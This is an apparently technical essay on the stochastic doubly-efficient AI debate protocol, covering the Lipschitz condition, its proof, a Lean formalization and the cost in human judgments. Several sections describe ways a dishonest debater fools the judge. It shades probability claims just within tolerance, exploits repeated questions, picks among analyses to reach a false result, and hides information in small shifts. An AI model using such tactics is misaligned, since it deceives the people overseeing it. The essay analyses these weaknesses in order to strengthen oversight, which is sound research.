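Misstating probabilities within the tolerance does little harm in the eleven-step review, but the harm can grow with the number of steps. Suppose a program puts 1,000 questions to people, one per step, and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If the probability of a yes is exactly 1 at every step, the output is always yes. If each probability is lower by 0.0005, the chance that the program outputs yes falls to 0.9995^1000, or about 0.61. The error is hard to notice at any single step, because a judge would have to ask about 2,000 people to expect one no.

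If A is dishonest, it can exploit this. Suppose the true probability at each step is 0.9985. The program then outputs yes only about 22% of the time, so the correct answer is no. A instead claims a probability of 1 at every step. Each claim is off by only 0.0015, which is within the protocol's tolerance of 1/600 for K = 1. A challenge from B would therefore almost certainly fail, and without a challenge the transcript ends in yes and A wins.

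When human answers are random, A can spread an error over so many entries that no single one reveals it. A can't do this when the answers are certain, because a single answer then exposes any wrong entry.

### The most that T small errors can do

If none of the oracle's probabilities changes by more than ε, the output probability of a T-step program changes by at most Tε. We can show this by replacing the true oracle with the altered one, one step at a time. The first run uses the true oracle throughout. In the second, the first answer comes from the altered oracle and the rest from the true one. In the third, the first two answers come from the altered oracle, and so on until all T do.

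Each run differs from the one before it at a single step. Call this step t. Everything before step t has the same distribution in both runs, and both use the true oracle after it. Given what has happened so far, let u be the chance that the program finally outputs yes if bit t is 1, and let v be that chance if bit t is 0. Replacing the probability at step t then changes the output probability by

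(change in the probability at step t) · (u − v),

averaged over everything that might have happened before. The first factor is at most ε in size and the second is at most 1, so each replacement changes the output by at most ε. The T replacements together change it by at most Tε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of replacement to prove their main theorem, swapping in A's claimed probabilities one step at a time.

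In the opening example, the bound is 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, and the actual drop is 0.39. In other cases, the bound can be far too high. Mechanical steps add no error because their probabilities don't depend on the oracle, and a human answer that hardly affects the output adds little because its u − v is small.

### The Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues control the total error by making an assumption about the program. In their Definition 6.1, a program M is *K-Lipschitz* at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

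sup_x |m(x) − m′(x)| < K · sup_z |p(z) − p′(z)|.

Here m(x) is the probability that M outputs 1 on input x when O answers its questions, and m′(x) is that probability when O′ answers them. The acceptance probabilities of a question z under the two oracles are p(z) and p′(z), and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. The left side is the largest difference, over all inputs x, between the program's output probabilities with the two oracles. The right side is K times the largest difference between the two oracles on any question z. If K = 5 and the oracles never differ by more than 0.01, the output probabilities differ by less than 0.05 on every input.

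Because of the Tε bound, every T-step program meets this condition with K of order T. The condition therefore excludes no program by itself, but it is useful only when K is much smaller than T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a real saving only if K grows more slowly than √T. The judge's sample grows with K², so at K = √T it would be at least as large as the number of answers needed to run the program by hand.

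K depends on the probabilities of the human judgments as well as on the program. If the program outputs yes only when all 1,000 steps pass, and each step is certain to pass, K is 1,000. If each step has only a 90% chance of passing, the output is almost certainly no, and reversing it would require raising every probability by nearly 0.1, so K is only 10.

K can also vary with the input. A review may be stable when the studies clearly agree and fragile when they are evenly split. Definition 6.1 requires one K for all inputs, but *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a computer-checked version in Lean that fixes the input and lets only O′ vary. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because it covers a program's stable inputs even if the program is fragile on others.

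### K for four kinds of program

The table compares four programs that each use about 1,000 human answers (1,001 for the votes, to avoid ties). The last column gives the chance of the correct output before and after every probability moves by 0.0005 in the harmful direction.

| Program | Acceptance probabilities | K | Chance of correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be yes | 1 | 1,000 | 1 → 0.61 |
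| The number of yes answers must be even | 0 or 1 | 1,000 | 1 → 0.68 |
| Majority vote | 2/3 | 4.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Majority vote, nearly tied | 0.507 | 25 | 0.67 → 0.66 |

When every answer must be yes, an error of ε at each of T steps lowers the output probability by 1 − (1 − ε)^T. For small ε this is almost exactly Tε, so K = T.

The second program computes the *parity* of the answers, meaning whether the number of yes answers is even or odd. Two changed answers cancel out, so the output is wrong only if an odd number of them change. This happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^T)/2, which is again close to Tε when ε is small. The program has a correct output only if one output has a probability of at least 2/3, which requires nearly certain answers. If each of 1,000 people had a 0.1% chance of giving the unexpected answer, the more likely output would have a probability of only about 0.57.

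A majority vote is much more stable. If each person says yes with probability 2/3, an altered oracle has to lower that to about 1/2 before the result is in doubt. The output can change by at most 1, and changing it that much takes a shift of about 1/6, so K is never more than 6, however many steps the vote takes. K approaches 6 as the number of voters grows.

In a nearly tied vote, the number of yes answers has a standard deviation of about √T/2. Changing each probability by about 1/(2√T) shifts the expected count by about one standard deviation, which is enough to change the result noticeably. K is therefore of order √T, or about 0.8√T when the program outputs yes with probability 2/3.

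This chance variation makes a close vote more stable. Li and colleagues consider a claim that rests on a majority of 99 published papers, each of which definitely supports it or definitely doesn't. If 50 papers support the claim, an error in any one of them reverses the result, so K is about 50. If each paper instead had close to an even chance of counting as support, K would be only about 8. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, which resembles K but allows the errors in different answers to be coordinated. They find that this sensitivity is n when n claims must all hold, and 4 when two thirds of the papers support a claim, however many papers there are.

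K limits how much small errors can affect the verdict, but not how much information they can reveal. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater that shifts its probability claims slightly to reveal something unrelated to the question under debate. Small shifts do not affect who wins, but the total information they reveal can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues add a check for discrepancies that persist over a window of rounds, which gives the verifier more work.

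Pooling evidence across steps could also expose the false claim in the opening example. If a judge asked 3,000 people about one randomly chosen step each, roughly four or five would say no, although A had claimed that nobody would. Pooling works here because every error is in the same direction and every step matters equally. In a more complicated program, A could make its errors cancel on average and still push the output in the direction it wanted.

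### Lowering K by asking several people

A program's author can often make K small by having the program ask each question many times and take the majority answer. For example, if every acceptance probability is at least γ away from 1/2, the program can take the majority of m independent answers to each of its T questions, where m is about 4(ln T)/γ².

If an altered oracle's probabilities all differ from the true ones by less than γ/2, every question keeps its majority answer, with a margin of at least γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random samples, each poll gives the minority answer with probability at most e^(−mγ²/2), or 1/T². When the minority answer is this unlikely, small changes in the probabilities barely affect a poll's result. If the largest difference between the oracles' probabilities is ε, the output changes by less than ε/γ over all T polls.

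If the oracles differ by γ/2 or more on some question, the output may change by as much as 1, which is at most 2/γ times the difference between the oracles. In both cases K is at most 2/γ, however long the program is. In the opening example, where every step is certain to pass, γ is 1/2, and polls of 111 people reduce K from 1,000 to at most 4.

The polls need no extra human time, but they make the transcript about a hundred times longer.

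Polling can also change the correct answer, as with the five-expert polls described earlier. If a yes requires all 1,000 steps to pass and each step has 90% support, the answer is almost certainly no when one person judges each step, but almost certainly yes when a majority vote of 173 people decides each step.

For a contract, majority approval of each clause is usually the better standard, since nobody would reject a contract because one lawyer in 1,000 misread a clause. But sometimes the 10% who object to a step have noticed a real flaw, and the majority will always outvote them.

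Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest similar redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. They study verification with one AI system instead of two and require the output to stay the same when any small fraction of the human answers changes. They consider this requirement natural because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much.

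That is a stronger requirement than a small K. In the program with 1,000 polls of 173 people, changing about 70 answers in a single poll, only 0.04% of all answers, would reverse the result. A verifier who checks answers at random would probably miss them, but in a debate, B can point to that poll.

Repeating a question does not help when the question is contested. At 51% support, γ is 0.01, so the formula requires about 276,000 answers per question and guarantees only that K is at most 200. At exactly 50%, no number of answers is enough. Polling can even increase K, because a contested question put to one person adds at most 1 to K, while the majority of 1,001 people can add about 25. The author often can't tell in advance which questions are contested, and a review's conclusion may depend on the trials that divide experts.

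The program could limit the effect of small errors by drawing the cutoff at random between 40% and 60% and passing a step if its support exceeds that cutoff. A one-point change in support would then change the chance of passing by at most five points, however many people the poll includes. But a step with 50% support would still pass only half the time, so a conclusion that depended on it would still have no correct answer.

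### Whether anyone can check K

The protocol assumes that M is K-Lipschitz, and no step of the debate tests this. The judge can't easily test it either, because K depends on the acceptance probabilities of every question the program might ask, including questions on paths the debate never takes. Measuring all of them would require the human work that debate is supposed to save. If the assumed K is too high, the guarantee still holds, but the judge collects more answers than necessary. If it is too low, A can win with a false claim. In the example where A overstated 1,000 probabilities by 0.0015 each, K was about 520, but the judge used the tolerance for K = 1.

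The problem is worse when A both proposes the plan and carries it out. The plan is then part of the program's input, so K has to cover every plan A might submit. If the program's initial inspection accepts a plan with 1,000 fragile steps, K has to be large enough to cover that plan.

The program's author can always bound K by the number of human questions, up to rounding, without knowing anything about people's answers. A better design can give a much smaller bound. If the program takes a single vote over all its answers, with a random threshold between 40% and 60%, K is about 5 for any oracle and any number of answers. But many tasks don't reduce to one vote, and the bound of 2/γ for repeated polls requires a promise about how divided people are.

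Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a program that doesn't satisfy it is hardly worth running. They point out that any estimate of human opinion will contain small errors, and if these can change the result, the result means little even when real people answer every question. They contrast the average of a population's answers, which small errors barely affect, with the parity, which a single error can flip.

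This is convincing for parity but less so for their own example of a contract, where every passage has to be right. A program that asks one person about each passage has K close to T, and their argument does apply to it, since a 0.05% rate of careless answers would make it reject a perfect contract of 1,000 passages about 39% of the time. But the problem comes from asking only one person, and whether the contract is sound is still a meaningful question. Polling several people about each passage would make the result stable as long as few passages are contested.

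The debaters could also test for fragility by running the program on their own predicted probabilities, changing them slightly, and seeing how much the output moves. This takes no human time. It can show that K is large but can't prove that K is small, because the program may be fragile to a change that nobody tried. Errors in the predictions could also make K look smaller than it is. For example, a vote with predicted support of 2/3 would have a K of about 5, but if real support is close to 51%, K is about 25.

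Li and colleagues have the opponent, B, do the checking. In their protocol, A divides a claim into subclaims, which combine by an agreed rule, and states whether each one is true. B can calculate how sensitive the conclusion is from these statements alone, without human answers, and A loses at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Measuring the sensitivity at the answers A states is enough, even if some of them are false. If A claims that two thirds of the papers support its conclusion and the conclusion is false, a paper that B picks by the prescribed rule has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false statement.

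Their protocol assumes definite answers, but a similar check might work for probabilities in a program whose list of questions is fixed. A would state all the probabilities in advance, and B would calculate K from them. K at the stated probabilities would work as well as K at the true ones, because the Lipschitz condition compares a given oracle with any other. This would be practical for simple programs such as votes, but much harder for the caffeine review, where A states probabilities along only one of an enormous number of paths.

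Li and colleagues also prove that checking a fragile argument requires looking up many human judgments when human judgment is a black box. Suppose a conclusion depends on n separate human judgments, all of which must be yes. A checker that is right at least three times in four has to look up at least n/2 of the answers, even if it can see the whole argument and an honest B is helping. This count includes the answers that B predicts for itself, so people may have to answer fewer than n/2 questions.

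## The theorem and its proof

When a program isn't fragile, a debate can settle its output with a number of human answers that doesn't grow with the length of the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 6.2. Suppose a K-Lipschitz program decides a yes-or-no problem in T steps, and each question it puts to people has length l. The protocol with probability claims and a shared coin then has these properties:

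- **Completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5.** As long as the honest side plays as prescribed, V accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5.
- **Debaters' work.** The honest debater needs time O(K²T log T).
- **Judge's work.** V needs time O(K² + l log T) and O(K²) human answers.

The guarantee is only that a single debate gives the right verdict three times in five, but the majority verdict of about 130 debates would be right 99% of the time. The honest debater has to estimate probabilities accurately in all T rounds, which adds a factor of log T to its running time. V's sample size doesn't need that factor because V runs at most one test per debate.

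### What the theorem assumes

The theorem relies on the earlier assumptions that the program gives a correct output on every input and has fragility at most K, that the human answers are independent draws with fixed probabilities, and that the debaters have free access to V's oracle and copies that can't communicate.

The theorem also needs one debater to play as prescribed, so it does not cover a debate in which both sides lie. Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two AI models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. Their point about truthfulness applies to Theorem 6.2, but the theorem does not require equal ability. The dishonest side can have unlimited computing power as long as the honest side can do its own polynomial amount of work.

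Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect the theorem to training by describing debate as a zero-sum game in which A's expected payoff is the probability that V accepts and B's is the probability that V rejects. The debater whose side is correct can therefore secure an expected payoff of at least 3/5 by playing as prescribed. This shows that a good honest strategy exists, but not that training would find it. The prescribed strategy is also not quite optimal, because A can do slightly better when defending a true claim by overstating its probabilities by less than V's tolerance.

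### Why a true claim wins

An honest A estimates each probability by averaging a large number of draws from the oracle. The proof uses a version of the *Chernoff bound*, which limits how far such an average can stray. If N independent answers each have probability p of being yes, the share of yes answers misses p by s or more with probability less than

2e^(−s²N/3).

In each round, A takes enough draws that its claim is within 1/(8d) of the true probability, except with probability 1/(50T). V takes fewer draws, and its estimate is within 1/(8d) of the true probability except with probability 1/50.

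If the debate runs to the end, each bit is sampled fairly with the probability A claimed. The transcript is therefore what the program would produce with an oracle that used A's claimed probabilities instead of the true ones. This oracle is close to the true one, so by the Lipschitz condition, the program's output probabilities under the two oracles are also close.

The proof also has to allow for B stopping the debate at a moment of its choice. It does so by working backward from the last round. Take any point with n rounds to go at which A's claims have all been accurate and B has not aborted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that V will accept from there with probability at least

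q · (1 − 1/(50T))^n.

Here q is the probability that a modified program outputs yes from the same point. The modified program uses the altered oracle, and when it is about to output yes, it switches to no 2% of the time.

With no rounds left, V simply outputs the last bit, so the bound holds. Now suppose it holds from the next round on. Three things can happen in the current round:

- A's estimate may be off by 1/(8d) or more. The proof counts this as a loss for A, and since it happens with probability less than 1/(50T), it costs one more factor of 1 − 1/(50T).
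- B may abort. A's claim and V's sample are then each within 1/(8d) of the true probability, except for a 2% chance that V's sample is off. They differ by less than 1/(4d), so V accepts with probability above 49/50. The modified program never outputs yes with a higher probability than 49/50, so the abort cannot push A below the bound.
- The debate may continue. The next bit is 1 with probability exactly p̂, just as it would be if the altered oracle had answered.

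The 2% switch is there for the second case. Without it, a B that was certain to lose could abort and gain a small chance of winning through V's sampling error, and the bound would fail.

At the start of the debate n equals T, and (1 − 1/(50T))^T is at least 49/50. The altered oracle differs from the true one by less than 1/d, so by the Lipschitz condition the output probability changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. A true claim starts from a probability above 2/3, so V accepts with probability at least

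(2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50)² = 0.66 × 0.9604 ≈ 0.634.

Most of the loss comes from the two factors of 49/50, one for V's possible error and one for A's. The altered oracle accounts for less than a percentage point. Its true effect is smaller still, below 1/1200, because an honest A is off by less than 1/(8d) in each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the looser figure of 1/150 for both halves of the proof, and the second half needs more of that allowance because A is dishonest there.

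### Why a false claim loses

If the claim is false, B is the honest side and aborts when A's claim differs from B's own estimate by 1/(2d) or more. The outcome depends on how far A's claim is from the true probability. The percentages in the table are for K = 1, where d is 150.

| Error in A's claim | With K = 1 | What B does | What V does if B aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/(8d) | Below 0.25 points | Continues, except with probability below 1/(50T) | May accept or reject |
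| From 3/(8d) to 3/(4d) | 0.25 to 0.5 points | May continue or abort | Rejects with probability above 49/50 |
| 3/(4d) or more | 0.5 points or more | Aborts, except with probability below 1/(50T) | Rejects with probability above 49/50 |

When A's error is small, the debate almost always continues, and the program behaves as if it had a slightly altered oracle. B might still abort by mistake, and V might then accept A's claim. Counting every such mistake as a win for A adds at most 1/(50T) per round to A's chance of winning, or 1/50 over the whole debate.

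When the error is in the middle range, whether B aborts depends on chance, but A gains little either way. If B aborts, V almost certainly rejects. If B continues, the claim is still within 3/(4d) of the truth, so the altered oracle stays within the 1/d that the proof allows.

A large error almost always leads to an abort and a rejection. A can win only if B fails to notice the error or V's sample misses it, and the probability that either happens is at most 1/25. A might still make a large error on purpose when the debate is going badly. For example, if an earlier bit has made a final yes nearly impossible, A can claim 0.9 where the truth is 0.5 and hope that V's sample misses the error. The proof allows for this with another modified program, which switches a no to a yes with probability 1/25.

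B's threshold is twice V's tolerance so that B almost never stops the debate over an error that V might accept. If the two were equal, A could get B to abort over such errors. Suppose a program asks people 1,000 questions, their answers to each are evenly split, and A misstates each probability by 0.225/d, which is just under the tolerance. B's estimate of the error would reach 1/(4d) by chance in about one round in a hundred, so over 1,000 rounds B would almost certainly abort. V would then test a claim that is within its tolerance and accept it about 93% of the time. A would therefore win most of its debates with a false claim, and more rounds would give it more chances to make B abort.

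With the proper threshold, the probability that V accepts a false claim has four parts. The program itself outputs yes with probability below 1/3, and the altered oracle adds at most 1/150, for a total of 0.34. Switching 1/25 of the remaining 0.66 from no to yes adds about 0.026, and B's mistaken aborts add 0.02:

0.34 + 0.66/25 + 1/50 ≈ 0.386.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues round 0.66/25 up to 1/25, which brings the total to exactly 2/5.

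### Repeated questions and the altered oracle

Both halves of the proof need a single altered oracle that matches A's claims throughout the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build it backward from the last round. In each round, they take the oracle built for the later rounds and change its answer to the current question to match A's claim.

This works if every question comes up only once. If the program asks the same question in rounds 5 and 80, the change for round 5 also replaces the probability the oracle was supposed to use in round 80. The proof also uses the same oracle for the rest of the debate whether the coin gives 1 or 0. But A might overstate the probability for a question after a 1 and understate it for the same question after a 0, and no oracle with one fixed probability per question can match both claims.

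An honest A has no reason to make such claims, but a dishonest one does. Suppose experts are evenly split on a question, and a program asks it two million times. The program outputs yes if the first million answers contain at least 1,000 more yeses than the second million. With real answers this happens about 8% of the time, so the correct output is no.

K is below 0.2 for this program under the printed definition, which compares the true oracle only with oracles that give the question some other fixed probability. Changing that probability affects both halves equally, so it can never raise the chance of a yes much above 8%. The judge could safely assume K = 1, which would give a tolerance of 1/600.

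Now suppose A claims a probability of 1/2 + 1/600 for each of the first million answers and 1/2 − 1/600 for each of the second million. The first half should then contain about 3,300 more yeses than the second, and the program outputs yes more than 99.9% of the time. B never sees a gap close to its threshold of 1/300, so it doesn't abort. V therefore accepts a false claim almost every time, even though the program meets the printed condition and B has played as prescribed.

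The problem is in the definition of K, not the idea of the proof. Including the whole transcript so far in each question fixes it. No question then comes up twice, and a 1 and a 0 always lead to different questions, so the altered oracle can match every claim A makes and the proof works. Adding only the round number would not be enough, because two different transcripts can reach the same question in the same round.

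The drawback is that K must cover more kinds of error. In the example, an altered oracle may now raise the probability in the first half and lower it in the second, so K rises from below 0.2 to about 900. The tolerance becomes so small that A's trick no longer works, but V would have to sample far more than the two million answers the program itself needs. Debate is then pointless for this program, which seems right, since tiny errors can change its output.

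Many ordinary programs also repeat questions without this difficulty. If a program asks 111 people the same question and takes the majority answer, A does the most damage by shifting every claim in the same direction. An oracle with a single fixed probability can match those claims, so both definitions give the same K for a single poll. The difference matters when a program compares answers with each other or counts them differently depending on what came before.

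### What the Lean version proves

The computer-checked version in Lean appears to avoid this gap. In the code Irving posted, each player receives the entire transcript so far in every round, and an oracle query can be a string of bits of any length. The posted debate code omits the printed protocol's separate program for selecting a few earlier bits for each step to read. If the oracle's question is the whole transcript, as this design suggests, no question can repeat and the two results of a coin flip can never lead to the same question. K would then have to cover errors that vary between points in the debate, as in the repair above.

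Lean accepts a theorem only if each step follows from the ones before, so a mistake like the overwritten probability could not slip through. But the result covers only what its definitions describe. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists what the code covers:

- It proves that the honest side wins with the stated probability, for A and for B.
- It counts the oracle queries each player makes, but no other computing time.
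- It doesn't cover memory use.

The code tracks each player's access to the oracle separately so that it can count their queries. The players' programs can't inspect the oracle directly, so they can learn its probabilities only by querying it. Otherwise, an honest A could read off the exact probability without taking a sample.

The Lean theorem gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness, while the paper gives 3/5 and 2/5. These bounds are equivalent, because rejecting a false claim with probability at least 3/5 is the same as accepting it with probability at most 2/5. Irving explained to another Lean user that both numbers in the theorem are probabilities of success and only need to be above 1/2. Other constants in the code differ from those in the paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise anyone who is unsure to trust the Lean versions.

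The Lean version uses an outside coin, which fits the way the code represents chance. The code allows only finitely many outcomes, so it can't directly express a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. As a result, the Lean proof doesn't cover the coin the debaters make through cross-examination. The fairness of that coin still depends on the separate argument that one honest number makes the sum fair.

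Irving describes the theorem as fairly simple and says the exercise was useful for learning Lean 4. He also hoped the code would be a basis for later results, including some in which the machines have a source of information that people don't.

### When A also proposes the plan

Theorem 6.2 assumes that the researcher supplies the program. In Theorem 7.2, A proposes a solution, called a *witness*, and the program then checks it. In the caffeine review, the witness is the plan and its justification.

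The debate itself doesn't change. If the claim is true, there is a plan that the program accepts with probability above 2/3, and an honest A submits it. If the claim is false, the program accepts every plan with probability below 1/3, so whatever A submits, B defends the truth in an ordinary debate. The bounds are therefore the same as in Theorem 6.2, with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5.

The bound on A's time counts only the time needed to defend the plan, not to find it, because the theorem assumes an honest A is given the plan as a witness. For a hard research question, finding a good plan might be most of the work, and an honest A that can't find one can't win even if the claim is true.

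The condition on false claims is also demanding, since it covers every plan A could think of. If a flawed plan convinces people well enough for the program to accept it with probability above 2/3, the claim counts as true under the theorem. If the program would accept the best available plan half of the time, the theorem gives no guarantee. An AI system that can predict human judgment well enough to play the honest side can use the same ability to search for a flawed plan that people will approve.

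Even if every plan is sound, A can get a false result by choosing among them. Suppose there are 20 reasonable ways to analyze the caffeine studies, and caffeine has no effect. If each analysis has a 5% chance of showing an effect by accident, and the chances are independent, at least one will show an effect 64% of the time. A can run all 20 in private and submit one that shows an effect. B can't win by objecting to any single step, because the plan is reasonable and A has carried it out correctly.

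The program has to guard against this itself. It could ask people whether an expert who hadn't seen the results would have chosen this plan over the usual alternatives, or it could require A to submit the plan before A can access the studies. A researcher who supplies the plan, as in Theorem 6.2, avoids the problem but has to devise the plan without A's help.

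## What the guarantee costs in human answers and debater computation

Theorem 6.2 limits the judge to O(K²) human answers, but the constant is very large. When B aborts, V collects 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K. That is about 19.9 million answers to a single question at K = 1, and 716 million at K = 6, the highest K possible for a vote with two-thirds support. Even if human answers barely affect the result, so that d is 1, V still needs about 880.

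Each of these people also has to read the question. The bound on V's time, O(K² + l log T), leaves out this reading time because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count each oracle answer as one step, however long the question is. If the question is whether a ten-page trial report contains a clear flaw, the sample requires reading 200 million pages. Even at ten seconds an answer, the pace of the online workers in Nie and colleagues' study, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to give all the answers.

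For most expert questions, the sample is also larger than the pool of qualified experts. If 5,000 experts are competent to judge a trial, V would have to ask each of them about 4,000 times when drawing independently. If each expert would always give the same answer, V could ask each one once and learn the acceptance probability exactly.

Running the program M by hand, without a debate, takes one human answer per question, so at most T answers. A single run also gives the correct output with probability above 2/3, slightly better than the 3/5 that the theorem guarantees for a debate. With the published constants, debate therefore saves human answers only if running the program by hand would take more than about 20 million times K² of them, and the caffeine review would take 300.

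Equivalently, K has to be below √T/4,460. That limit is 0.22 for a program with a million human questions and about 7 for one with a billion. In a nearly tied vote, K is about 0.8√T, so the test takes nearly 13 million times as many answers as the vote, whatever the number of voters.

### Loose constants and a real limit

Many of these human answers are needed only because of the bound the proof uses. The proof sets V's sample size with a Chernoff bound that has s²N/3 in its exponent. Hoeffding's inequality has 2s²N, six times as large, so 3.3 million answers are enough at K = 1.

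The margins allow a much larger reduction in human answers. A false claim starts with a probability of up to 1/3, and the theorem lets it rise to 2/5, an allowance of 1/15. Choosing d = 150K reserves only a tenth of this allowance for shaded probabilities and most of the rest for mistakes by V and the debaters. But the debaters can make their mistakes smaller and rarer by drawing more predicted answers, which takes no human time.

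Suppose V's sample is within v of the true probability 99% of the time, and the debaters' estimates are almost always within v/10. V can then set its tolerance at 1.1v and B its threshold at 2.2v, and A can misstate a probability by at most 2.3v without B almost certainly noticing. At K = 1, v can be 0.0257, which takes 4,000 answers by Hoeffding's inequality. A false claim then wins with probability at most

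1/3 + 0.059 + 0.006 + 0.001 ≈ 0.399,

where the last three terms allow for shaded claims, V's errors and the debaters' errors. This is the same guarantee as in the theorem, with 5,000 times fewer answers.

| How V's sample size is set | K = 1 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | 19.9 million | 716 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality, same margins | 3.3 million | 119 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality, new margins | 4,000 | 144,000 |

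V would need more human answers if the debaters were less accurate. If their estimates could be off by as much as V's, V would need about 19,000 answers at K = 1, and each debater's estimate could be off by up to 1.2 percentage points.

The K² factor remains whatever constants are chosen. In a sample of N answers to an evenly split question, the share of yes answers has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), so V needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to detect an error of ε. V has to detect errors of order 1/K, because A could otherwise shift every claim by that much and change the result.

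The Lean version has different constants but guarantees the same 3/5, so the same limit applies. A test of this kind would need about 1,400 answers at K = 1, even with perfectly informed debaters and exact tail probabilities in place of Hoeffding's inequality.

The limit is less severe when almost everyone agrees. If A claims a probability of exactly 1, a single no refutes it, and V needs on the order of K answers rather than K². In the program where all 1,000 answers must be yes, K is 1,000, and V needs 20 trillion answers under the published rule. Waiting for a single no would take about 78,000. Having people answer the program's 1,000 questions directly would still take far fewer answers.

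### What the honest debater has to compute

The honest debater draws 192d² ln(100T) predicted answers per step. For a program with 1,000 human questions and K = 1, this is about 50 million draws per step and 50 billion in all. The number per step grows slowly with T, reaching about 80 million for a million questions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the honest debater's extra work as at most a logarithmic factor, which is true if K and the constant are ignored. The full bound in Theorem 6.2 is O(K²T log T), so at K = 6 the same 1,000 questions would take about 1.8 trillion draws.

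A language model could avoid nearly all of this sampling. When it predicts a yes-or-no answer, it computes a probability for each word it might produce, so the debater can read off the probability instead of estimating it from 50 million draws. This makes the debater's computation feasible. The theorem includes the draws because its debaters have access to human judgment only as a black box.

### How often the judge has to ask anyone

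V samples only after an abort, and most debates might never reach one if A avoids large misstatements. If one debate in 1,000 ends in an abort, debates at K = 1 need an average of about 20,000 answers each. Training takes many debates, though, and 100,000 debates at this rate would need two billion answers, or 400,000 with the new margins above.

But if B would certainly lose by continuing, it does no worse by aborting. Training would therefore not discourage aborting, and B could force a full sample in most of the debates it was going to lose.

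A small penalty for failed challenges would fix this. V wrongly rejects an honest claim with probability below 1/50, so a penalty of 3% of the prize would make B lose on average by challenging baselessly. An honest B would rarely incur the penalty, because V upholds its challenges at least 98% of the time. The penalty could go to A to keep the game zero-sum.

The published constants also matter less than the result the paper sets out to show, that the number of answers need not grow with T. The 4,000-answer version largely supports this defense. Still, human judgment is expensive, and Theorem 6.2 doesn't provide tight bounds on the number of human queries, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list among the challenges for debate theory in their conference slides.

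### The price of a reliable verdict

Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to 1%, though Hoeffding's inequality gives a more conservative figure of about 230. If every debate ended in an abort, about 230 debates would require 4.6 billion human answers at K = 1.

Repeating the program inside a single debate requires far fewer human answers. A runs M about 60 times in one long transcript, and the majority output decides the result. B can still abort only once, so V still tests only one probability. A's shading changes the chance of a yes in each run by less than 1/150, which leaves it near 1/3 for a false claim, and a majority of 60 such runs is almost never wrong. V needs a slightly larger sample because its own error must also fall below 1%, but about 26 million answers would be enough, instead of billions. Most of the extra work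 for higher confidence then falls on the debaters, whose transcript becomes 60 times longer.

### Two cheaper routes

If every question has a clear majority, the deterministic protocol needs only a small change. A writes the majority answer at each human step, B names a step where A's answer is wrong, and V polls people on that step. If at least two thirds of the pool agree on every question, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 83 answers are enough for V to find the right majority 99% of the time, and an exact calculation lowers this to about 45. The number doesn't depend on K or T, and the verdict is 99% reliable without repetition.

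This route is also easier for the debaters. A debater that predicts 60% of people would say yes still writes the correct answer when the true figure is 90%.

The number of answers V needs rises quickly as opinion becomes more divided, from 230 at 60% support to 921 at 55% and about 23,000 at 51%. At an exact tie there is no majority, and an honest A can lose whichever answer it writes down. V could accept A's answer on close questions, but then a dishonest A could settle all of them in its own favor. Following majorities can also change the program's correct output, as in the eleven-step review.

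A program that only takes a vote can be replaced by random sampling, without a debate. Suppose a program asks one person about each of a million papers and outputs the majority answer. A researcher can instead pick papers at random and ask one person about each. If overall support is either above two thirds or below one third, 83 answers give the right result 99% of the time, even if individual papers are contested, because only the overall share matters. The stochastic protocol would require 716 million answers for the same vote, compared with one million for asking about every paper.

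Chen and colleagues extend this kind of spot check to more complicated programs, as long as changing a fraction ε of the answers can't change the output. Their single prover commits to all the questions and answers in the computation, and the verifier checks a few at random. To change the output, the prover has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, so on the order of 1/ε checks will probably find a false one. With ε = 1/6, 26 random checks would find one 99% of the time. The verifier also has to confirm that the prover asked the right questions, and most of the techniques in their proof are for this step. The version that needs only O(1/ε) oracle queries is secure only against a prover limited to polynomial time.

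In Chen and colleagues' model, the oracle's answers are definite, so a noisy version would need a poll at each check. The model also can't cover every program. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system of this kind works for all computations with an oracle. If the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check every one.

The stochastic protocol is still useful for programs with contested questions when a simple vote won't work because later questions depend on earlier answers. The program also has to be very long and its result stable. An example might be a review of 100,000 trials in which each decision to keep a trial determines which trials the experts compare next. If K were 1, the version with new margins would need at most 4,000 answers instead of 100,000 or more, while the published version would need 20 million.

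### What "a constant number of queries" means

In the same slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize their result as "Only O(1) queries to human judgement are made". This is literally true for definite answers, since V asks at most one person one question. For noisy answers, the theorem's bound is O(K²), which is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with T if K doesn't. The slides' informal theorem omits K, so a reader could easily take "constant" to mean a handful of queries.

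Debates over arguments built from subclaims may also need many repetitions, even without noise. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent follows a false claim down to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, where ρ limits the sensitivity. After h levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 debates are needed for a 99% chance. This is far fewer than the roughly 970,000 subclaims at the bottom if each claim splits into 99. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the order of ρ^h queries, again counting the debaters' own.

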